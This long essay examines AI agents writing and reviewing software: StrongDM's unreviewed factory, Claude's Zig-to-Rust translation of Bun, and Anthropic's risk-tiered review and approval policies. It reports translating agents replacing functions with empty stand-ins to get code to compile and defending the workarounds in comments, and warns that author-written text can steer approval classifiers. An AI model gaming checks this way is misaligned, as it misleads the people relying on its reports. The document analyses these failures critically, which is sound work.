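So the team wrote scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on examples it hasn't seen. A scenario might have a new accountant ask for the payroll spreadsheet in a chat, a manager agree, and the accountant open it. An AI model judges whether the user got what they wanted.

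Much of StrongDM's software itself contains AI agents, so the same scenario can end differently each time. The team therefore runs the scenarios many times and calculates a score:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all observed runs.

Thousands of runs an hour would soon exceed outside services' limits. The team had agents build imitations, which it calls digital twins, of Okta (which manages company logins), Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, also used the popular client libraries, which are ready-made code for connecting to the real services, and aimed to make the twins fully compatible with them. A twin can also imitate failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service.

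### What StrongDM published and what it left out

Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the twins, in which many simulated employees requested access to simulated systems. StrongDM has also released about 32,000 lines of code for a program that stores AI conversations, so outsiders can at least inspect one product.

McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, nor the score the team considers good enough for release. It also includes no count of faults users found, no outside security audit and no comparison with human-reviewed code. A later summary on StrongDM's website again describes the method as agents working without human review. The demonstrations show that three people could build a lot of working software in three months, but they don't provide a fault rate for the decision rule or show that the software keeps unauthorized users out.

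### Objections to the factory

Willison found it remarkable that anyone would build security software this way. A satisfaction score is a poor measure of security because someone who gets too much access has no reason to be dissatisfied. Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios 200 times each. In one scenario, a dismissed employee tries to open the payroll spreadsheet and succeeds every time. If every other run goes well, the score is still 98%, and it would be 100% if nobody had thought to include that scenario.

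The team could reply that it can add such a scenario as soon as someone thinks of it, and that the twins make it easy to try thousands of intruders. It could also require every security scenario to pass, whatever the average. McCarthy doesn't say whether the team does either. Even if it did, it would test only the attacks a person or an agent had imagined.

Stanford Law School's post on the factory objects to agents judging agents, because a judge may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both are the same kind of model. The post also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Hiding the scenarios from the agents helps, but the results presumably guide their next attempt. After enough attempts, an agent could fit its code to scenarios it has never read.

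StrongDM has a partial answer to this, because it didn't write the client libraries. If one of them fails to work with the Okta twin, the twin is wrong, regardless of an AI judge's verdict. The twins also provide repeatable conditions, according to StrongDM's *Techniques*. An ordinary program could therefore check whether the dismissed employee's file opened, and the AI would only have to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a reply was helpful. But a twin can be wrong in ways the libraries don't reveal. If it cut off a dismissed employee at once but the real service took a minute, the software could pass every run and still let the employee in during that minute.

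The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, has room for improvement. Willison put that at $20,000 a month and said it would make the approach far less interesting to him. At the $50 per change assumed earlier, the same money would pay for reading 20 changes a day, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the token spending also covers writing the code. McCarthy argues that cheap code has made thorough testing affordable, since engineers once wouldn't have proposed building a copy of Slack to test against. A team can also reuse a twin to test every later change, but has to pay again for each reading.

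The Stanford Law School post leaves open who is legally liable when the software fails. It adds that customers couldn't judge an honest account of how the software was made, because no industry standard sets a sufficient satisfaction score and no audit method covers software tested against replicas. A seller could offer a warranty tied to its scores or the accuracy of its replicas, but the post says nobody has done so, partly because insurers wouldn't know how to price it. The post also raises the concern that nobody would know how to repair such software after a failure. An agent could probably repair many faults, but the team would have to judge each repair with the same kind of checks that had missed the fault.

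### How Claude translated Bun

Sumner began Bun in 2021 in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun's code sometimes released memory too early, twice or never, which caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so the team would never have done it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's model.

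He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of stored data. After a trial on three files, he had up to 64 agents at a time work through all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for faults, and another made corrections.

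The reviewing agents saw only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them found that a piece of code, which had compiled and looked plausible, released memory that another component was still using and would later release again.

When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, when the agents were asked to make everything compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, a shortcut much like answering "true" to every test, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

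The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. On 5 May, Sumner still said there was a very high chance of throwing all the code away, according to heise's *AI Porting*. He merged it on 14 May, after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

### What the tests covered and what people read

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they didn't depend on whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. Willison (2026) called this crucial because the old tests could serve as a standard for the new program. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Some checked for memory leaks or used up all the machine's network connections, and one changed a running website 100 times to see whether Bun picked up each change. Sumner says that the team didn't skip or delete any tests and that he personally checked they were running.

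Sumner, who knew the old program extremely well, read the translation guide, monitored the agents' output, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions. He also read "a lot of the code" beside the original, though he doesn't say how much. The change added 1,009,272 lines, or about 92,000 for each of the 11 days, so he can't have read it all.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, calls the code unreviewed and asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for a million new lines. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the translation as a disciplined procedure, citing the guide, the trial run and the other preparations. This defense answers the charge of carelessness but not Kelley's question about the tests.

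A better answer is that the translation only had to be at least as good as the old program, and Rust's compiler checks for many of the memory faults the tests had missed. But the compiler and the tests can't detect every fault, and both missed some in Bun.

### Faults after the merge and after the release

Sumner released the new version gradually. People could try it in a test edition, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran on it from 17 June. By 8 July he had counted 19 regressions (things that worked before the translation but not after it), and the team had fixed them all. One regression per 53,000 lines added is impressive, but the count includes only those that somebody had found.

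Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but works differently. In one place, the program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig ran that step in every version of the program. Rust removes this kind of assertion from the version users get, so the file was added only in developers' own copies. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust code side by side would have seen matching lines and needed to know Rust's rule to catch the fault.

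Another fault would have been easier to find by reading the code than by testing it. An agent had set a storage size to 64 where the original used up to 2,048, and a comment that a reader could have noticed called the number a temporary stand-in. The change cut the number of long file names that Bun could remember from 8.4 million to 270,272. Large projects reached the new limit and exposed an old mistake, which made Bun crash. A test would have needed an unusually big project to reveal the fault.

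Two days after the merge, the team strengthened 36 places with security problems that an attacker might have been able to reach, according to *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). In one of them, Bun could reuse an encrypted connection without checking the server's name, even for code that required that check. These problems had got past more than a million checks. The change summary doesn't separate the ones introduced by the translation from those already in the Zig version.

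The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which interpret code and other structured text. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of odd inputs and looks for crashes. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Sumner says the team had already been fuzzing other parts of the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team had told Zig's developers it wasn't fuzzing anything.

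The public release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1, released two weeks later, list about 15 regressions in 1.4.0. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, some downloads lost their last part, and a command for deleting a folder and its contents failed. The next day's release fixed two more regressions, which 1.4.1 had introduced. Bun's notes describe a memory leak and a naming error that stopped some programs from loading.

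The translation may not have caused all of these faults. Bun's announcement of version 1.4 also describes rewritten web-server code, a new implementation of data streams and many other features. The notes don't show which work caused which faults.

The translation also fixed faults. In the old version, every use of a particular build command leaked about 3 MB. After 2,000 builds, the old version was using 6.7 GB of memory, while the new one used 0.6 GB. Prisma, a database company, ran the same script on both versions and confirmed a leak in the old one. In a statement that Sumner quotes, its engineers said the new version handled their problem cases perfectly.

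### The advantage of an old program

Bun's old code determined some behavior that nobody had documented. When a certain kind of text contained an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the last one. The Rust version crashed until the team changed it to ignore the byte too. New software has no old version to compare against. If neither the specification nor the scenarios mentioned odd lengths, the agent would choose how to handle them, and nothing would reveal a bad choice.

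Bun's tests were also more independent of the agent than StrongDM's scenarios are of its factory. They predated the translation, and years of use had already shown which behaviour mattered. StrongDM's team was developing its scenarios alongside its software, so a misunderstanding of what customers need could affect both.

But an old program isn't always right. Until version 1.4.1, one of Bun's functions for making web requests could check a server's security certificate against a name in the request instead of the name in the web address. Node.js, an older program that Bun imitates, does the same in a similar function, so a test comparing this behavior in the two programs would have passed. Bun's developers later called this behavior an insecure default because some applications copy the name in the request from their users' input.

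The comparison also doesn't help with features that exist in no other program, where Bun's developers are in the same position as StrongDM's. For features Bun shares with Node.js, they can use Node.js's own tests, and the number of those test files that Bun passes rose to 3,743 in version 1.4.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* concludes that anyone repeating the project would need an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. Bun's Rust files closely follow the Zig ones, so people who understood the old program can still find their way around the new one. Under StrongDM's rules, engineers gain no such familiarity with the code.

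### What tests can establish

A test shows what happened on one run, but a claim such as "nobody without permission can open this file" covers every possible run, and there are usually far too many to try. Even a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. A computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

| Property | What running the program can show | What else it needs |
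|---|---|---|
| Correct results | The program gets particular cases right | Someone who knows the right answers |
| Same behaviour as an old version | Both versions agree on the inputs tried | Reading for rules that differ between the languages |
| Speed and memory use | How the program performs under a realistic load | Runs long enough to expose slow leaks |
| No crashes on damaged input | Fuzzing finds many crashes | Separate checks for wrong answers that cause no crash |
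| No access without permission | Particular attempts fail | Reading all the access rules, or a proof |
| No memory errors, whatever other code does | Particular runs cause none | A compiler's proof, and reading where it doesn't apply |
| The right behaviour to want | How people react when they try it | A decision by the people responsible |

Rust's documentation describes this limit in Miri, a program that looks for undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the language doesn't guarantee. Code is definitely faulty if Miri finds any, but when it finds none, the developers may just need to test more inputs.

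A proof can cover every run of a program. Whenever Rust's compiler accepts a program, it provides a limited proof, because its rules exclude whole classes of memory error in ordinary code. Programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as calling code in another language. In July 2026 these sections made up about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust, so people checking its memory safety can start by reading the unsafe sections.

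But they have to read beyond the marked lines. Soon after the merge, someone showed that a function in Bun let ordinary Rust code refer to memory the program had already released. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that the fault appeared only under specific patterns of use and that the proposed fix was to mark the whole function as unsafe. A reader could have found the fault by considering what other code might do with the function, even if no code in Bun did so yet.

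For access control, a team could similarly keep the code that grants permission small, then read it all or prove that it follows a stated rule. The team would still have to choose the right rule. A proof that only people on a list can open the payroll spreadsheet doesn't keep out a dismissed employee who is still on the list.

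## Approval scaled to risk: the Claude Code team

Nobody reviews any of the code that StrongDM's team produces. The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code instead decides for each change how many people must approve it, and sometimes requires none. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes the process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and changes arrive faster than people can read them. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily merged changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

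The team considers "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. It wants most changes to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it hasn't saved time, because people are spending it on repairs.

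### One change, from start to finish

Suppose an engineer on the team asks Claude to add a search box for old sessions. The feature is invented, but the steps are the team's:

1. **Checks before submission.** Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which looks for common mistakes. It might also compare a screenshot of the search box with the design. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reviews the changed lines.
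2. **CI.** The engineer opens a pull request, and automatic checks test the change on several platforms and package the program. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. **AI review.** Several agents look for bugs at the same time. Other agents, the verifiers, vote on each finding, and the surviving findings are ranked by severity. If one agent reports that the search crashes on an empty session, the verifiers judge whether that can really happen.
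4. **Security review.** This is a separate pass. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Approval.** A classifier, which sorts changes by risk, asks for no person, one or two.
6. **Merge queue.** The checks run again on the newest main code with the change applied. If a colleague has just renamed a function that the search box uses, the tests fail here, even though both changes passed separately.
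7. **Staged release.** The search box starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off. Anthropic's employees use it first, then people who have chosen to get the latest version early, and finally everyone else.
8. **Rollback.** The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, release a correction or revert the change.

Changes to some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. paddo lists billing, the auto-updater and CI files, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. These files are sensible choices. A billing fault can charge many customers the wrong amount before anyone notices. A broken auto-updater may stop users from receiving the fix. A bad change to the CI files could switch off checks that every later change relies on.

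### What the automated reviewer finds

The AI review in step 3 is also a product, which Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March. The share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic started using it. The reviewer found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

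These figures measure how often the reviewer comments. They don't show what share of faults it catches, and a reviewer that commented on everything would score 100%. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests most of the comments were worth reading. But an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it without marking it incorrect, so the true share of false alarms could be higher.

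One of Anthropic's examples is a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. A rule that required fewer people to approve short changes would have classed this one as safe.

A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches a third of the faults that other checks miss, as Anthropic estimated from its past incidents, and 3.7% of changes contain such a fault, as in the repair study. Under the decision rule, the review is worth paying for if a fault would cost more than about $1,600. This is only a rough guide because the two percentages come from different software, but many faults in a commercial product would cost more than that.

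More review isn't always better, however. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Each correction gives the reviewer new lines to examine, and some corrections introduce new bugs. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo reports. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) says the team also described a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. Reviewing existing code can be valuable, though. In the storage software TrueNAS, Anthropic's reviewer noticed that an old bug beside the changed lines was silently wiping stored encryption keys.

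The team also tests the reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case, and it drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise the score. This partly solves the problem of new model versions, since the team can try a new one on old faults before relying on it. But the test cases include only faults that caused incidents, so a reviewer could score higher and still miss a kind of fault that nobody has noticed yet. According to InfoQ, the team acknowledges that it still lacks one control.

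### More merges and fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If lighter human review had let through many more obvious failures, that share would probably have risen. The figures are therefore good evidence that quality didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence that the new process improved it.

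One reason is that the mix of work may have changed. Suppose that in June the team merged 500 routine changes and reverted 1% of them, and merged 500 risky changes and reverted 9%. It would have reverted 50 of 1,000 changes, or 5%. If by September it was merging 1,500 routine changes and still 500 risky ones, with the same revert rates, it would have reverted 60 of 2,000, or 3%. The reverted share would have fallen by 40% although neither kind of change had become safer. The number of reverts would also have risen, and users are affected by the number of failures rather than the share.

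The team can also deal with a fault by turning off a flag or releasing a quick correction, in which case there may be no revert to count. Reverts and repairs can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for Codex in the GitHub studies. *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous comment on the process, raises the possibility that the team selects low-risk work for its agents and that it handles some failures with flags.

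Some faults also take longer to appear. The team published its figures on 15 October, when changes from late September had been in use for only a few weeks. A setting that Google left blank caused the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud a year later.

Finally, Claude, which wrote most of the code, was improving over the same period. In a July talk by the team, which Willison published as a transcript, a speaker called Anthropic's new Fable models a "totally different step change improvement". If Claude was making fewer mistakes, reverts could have fallen under the old process too. To separate these causes, the team would have to send similar changes through both processes and compare the results over several months.

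Anthropic has a commercial interest in the figures. It repeated them in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), which announced a set of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests. However, the announcement also says that Claude's review is one layer of a broader process.

### Claude reviewing Claude

The main criticism of the process is that the same model writes the code and reviews it. The programmer paddo, who otherwise admires the process, points out that the agents looking for bugs, the agents voting on them and the security reviewer are all Claude, so they share any blind spot Claude has.

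Suppose each of five reviewing agents catches half of all faults. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss the same fault about 3% of the time ((1/2)^5, or 1/32). But if every copy of the model catches the same half, five agents miss 50% of faults, just as one does. The real miss rate must lie somewhere in between, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell where. Littlewood and Strigini described the same difficulty with separately written programs.

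The verifiers vote on findings that another agent has already made, so they can remove false alarms but can't report a fault that the other agents missed. They may also reject a correct finding if they share the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

paddo tested for shared mistakes by having models repeat real changes from a large codebase and checking the results with the original tests. One version of Claude, Opus, failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol repeatedly left out an instruction to users that another Claude model, Sonnet, never omitted in 80 runs. So running the same model again often repeats the mistake. A different model doesn't always help, though, because on one change every model failed.

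paddo also looked at logs of reviews from 20 September to 27 October, in which a second company's model had often examined code after Claude. In 51 of them, the second model was reviewing a change that Claude had already reviewed. It found at least one real bug in 45 of the 51 reviews, and a serious one in 29. In one change, a refund counted twice if the payment service Stripe was slow to respond, and two other models found this independently. The logs also include the unprotected control server described earlier.

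The result sounds alarming, but paddo lists several weaknesses:

- Claude had been reviewing at medium effort, so a more thorough setting might have caught more.
- Some commits arrived between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new and Claude had never had a chance to find them.
- One big pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings.
- A small AI model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

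The 29 reviews found 44 serious bugs in only about ten changes, so the number of separate cases is small. Claude also decided which of the other models' findings were real, and it rejected about a quarter of them. If it shares a blind spot with the author, it might have rejected some correct ones. Any second reviewer will find something, and paddo doesn't report what a second review by Claude would have found in the same changes, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the benefit came from using a different company's model.

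They do show that code can pass a Claude review and still contain serious faults that another model can find. A second model is an inexpensive addition to the review of a billing change, as long as someone checks its findings. Teams have less reason to use one on every change, since about one finding in four was wrong.

The criticism also leaves out some of the team's safeguards. CI runs the code, though Claude may have written many of the tests, and the type checker is independent of Claude's habits. Employees then use each feature before customers do. The reviewing agent in step 1 starts without the author's reasoning, which should stop it from simply accepting the author's explanation.

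Shared blind spots would do most harm if the classifier had them too. If Claude fails to detect that a change is dangerous, the review finds nothing, and a classifier built on the same model puts the change in the lowest tier, where no person looks at it. The fixed list of files protects against this, because a person must look at a change to billing even if every model rates it harmless.

People can supply the independent view that another copy of Claude can't, but they need to know the code. According to InfoQ, the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code, which is probably true of any program its size. It matters more that somebody understands each part, and a person who approves changes to a part without ever reading it will eventually stop understanding it. The team's rule, "You land it, you own it", makes whoever merges a change responsible for it. As with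 Willison and his endpoints, a person can be responsible for a fault without having been able to see it.

### A policy file for other teams

In March, Anthropic described approving a pull request as "still a human call". On 23 November the company released Claude Approvals, a public beta that lets other teams write down rules like the Claude Code team's and allows Claude to approve some changes. GitHub had already introduced a similar feature for Copilot in September, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026).

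A team writes its rules in a file kept with the code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, each rule specifies which files it covers, how many people must approve a change to them, and whether Claude may approve it too. A rule can depend on facts about the pull request, such as how many lines changed, who opened it or which branch it would change. It can also depend on a classifier's assessment of, for example, how risky the change is. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins. Claude doesn't approve changes to files that no rule covers.

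A simple policy might have three rules:

| Files | People needed | What Claude may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Two, or one if the automated reviewer passes the change | Comment, or approve if the reviewer passes it |
| Ordinary code | Two | Comment |
| Billing | Two, not counting the author | Comment |

Unless the table excludes the author, they count as one of the people needed and don't have to approve anything. A change to ordinary code therefore needs approval from one colleague. The strictest rule for any part of a pull request applies to all of it, so a pull request that changes both ordinary code and a test still needs one colleague. If it also changes a billing file, it needs two colleagues.

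The team could use the other facts to add human reviewers. It might ask for a second colleague when a change to ordinary code exceeds 1,000 lines, or when a bot opened the pull request. It could also use a classifier to check whether the change affects how users log in and, if so, bring in someone from the security team.

### How a change can merge unseen

*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command called /ship. An engineer might ask Claude to update some tests and then run /ship. Claude then commits the work, opens a pull request in the engineer's name, reviews it and fixes the problems it considers real.

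The automated reviewer then passes the change. Under the first rule it now needs one person, and the engineer counts as that person by being the author. Claude approves the change, which can satisfy GitHub's own settings if they require one approval. If the engineer has turned on automatic merging, GitHub then merges the change without anyone having read it, even though everyone has followed the policy.

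Anthropic warns about several other ways that unreviewed changes can merge. If a rule requires no human approval, a bot's pull request can merge without anyone looking at it. A rule that lets Claude approve changes doesn't itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or machine has examined. The policy also blocks nothing unless the team marks the check as required in GitHub.

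Unread changes to tests can do harm, even though tests don't run on customers' machines. A weakened test can let later faults through, and the xz attacker hid the backdoor in test data. Anthropic's example of a lighter rule is for test fixtures, which are often data of this kind.

The team can close this gap by excluding the author from the count for tests as well, so that a colleague must always approve. The policy would then save much less time. A compromise is to exclude the author only when a change deletes or weakens an existing test, if the team can detect such changes reliably.

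### Letting a classifier remove reviewers

In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) supports having a written policy but objects to one that Anthropic offers as a starting point. Under that policy, one person is enough for nearly any change that passes Claude's review, and the change's author counts as that person.

Mawer is most worried about files that affect other changes. Claude Approvals always asks for human approval for changes to the policy itself and a few other files. The list doesn't include the standing instructions that coding agents read, or the folder that usually holds a project's CI settings. One bad line in the instructions can affect everything an agent writes from then on. The Claude Code team always requires human approval for CI files, so customers who adopt the permissive policy get less protection than Anthropic gives itself. Osmani notes that /ship refuses to commit changes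 to these files, but an engineer can still commit them by hand without involving a second person.

Similarly, an open finding from the automated reviewer blocks the merge on the Claude Code team, but according to Anthropic, the reviewer's check in the product never blocks a merge by itself. Customers who want it to must set that up separately.

Classifiers read text that the author wrote, and Anthropic warns that this text can steer their answers and so reduce the approval that a change needs. An author could describe a change to the login system as a small tidying-up, on purpose or because an agent wrote the description. Mawer's remedy is to let classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. A wrong answer then leads to some unnecessary reading, whereas under the permissive policy it could let a dangerous change through.

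This is a good rule for most teams. Faulty changes looked much like sound ones in the repair study, so a classifier has little evidence that a change is free of faults. It can more easily recognise that a change affects payments or passwords. But a team that follows the rule can reduce human review only by naming files in advance, so a spelling correction in an important file still needs a colleague's review. The Claude Code team accepts more risk by letting its classifier choose the lowest tier, though it has staged releases and rollback to limit the damage.

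Anthropic recommends starting in observe mode, which shows what the policy would decide without enforcing it. Observe mode can still reduce review. ryanvale (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* that when a policy covers every file in a pull request, Claude's automatic review usually stops unless a rule requests it. GitHub also treats the observe-mode result as a pass, so a team could see a green mark on code that no human or AI had reviewed. Before relying on the policy, a team should open a few pull requests of each kind and confirm that the expected reviews take place.

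### Record or risk

Willison based his argument for reading less on who wrote the code, but the rules in a policy file mostly concern the change itself. The choice of files reflects how much damage a fault could do, which is *L* in the decision rule. A clean result from the automated reviewer lowers the fault rate *p* for that change. Anthropic's examples of facts that a rule can use don't include how many of the model's earlier changes proved faulty.

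An approval rule can depend on who opened the pull request, so it could take that person's track record into account. A company could require an extra colleague to approve newcomers' changes, much as Amazon reportedly proposed for junior engineers who use AI. But /ship opens pull requests in the engineer's name, so such a rule would treat code the engineer wrote carefully by hand the same as an agent's code that the engineer never looked at.

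Claude's record matters less directly. In the July talk, a member of the Claude Code team recalled often having to say no to Claude and ask whether it had checked a particular file. Each new model let the team delegate more, and the revert and incident rates show whether the team has delegated too much. This resembles the rules for inspecting a supplier's deliveries, except that people decide when to tighten the inspection. The record also reflects the whole process, including the tests, the reviewer and the staged release, not just Claude's work.

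The record influences how much human approval the team thinks it can do without, and the team decides which changes can skip approval based on their risk. This is safer than relying on the record alone, because a good record on documentation may not carry over to billing.

But a single revert rate for all changes can look good even when the changes that no person approves are getting worse, as long as the rest improve. claudenews also warns that the "low-risk" category may grow unnoticed, which would be another case of normalization of deviance. Counting reverts separately for each tier would reveal some of these problems. To find faults that never led to a revert, someone would still have to read a random sample of the changes that the classifier had exempted from human review.
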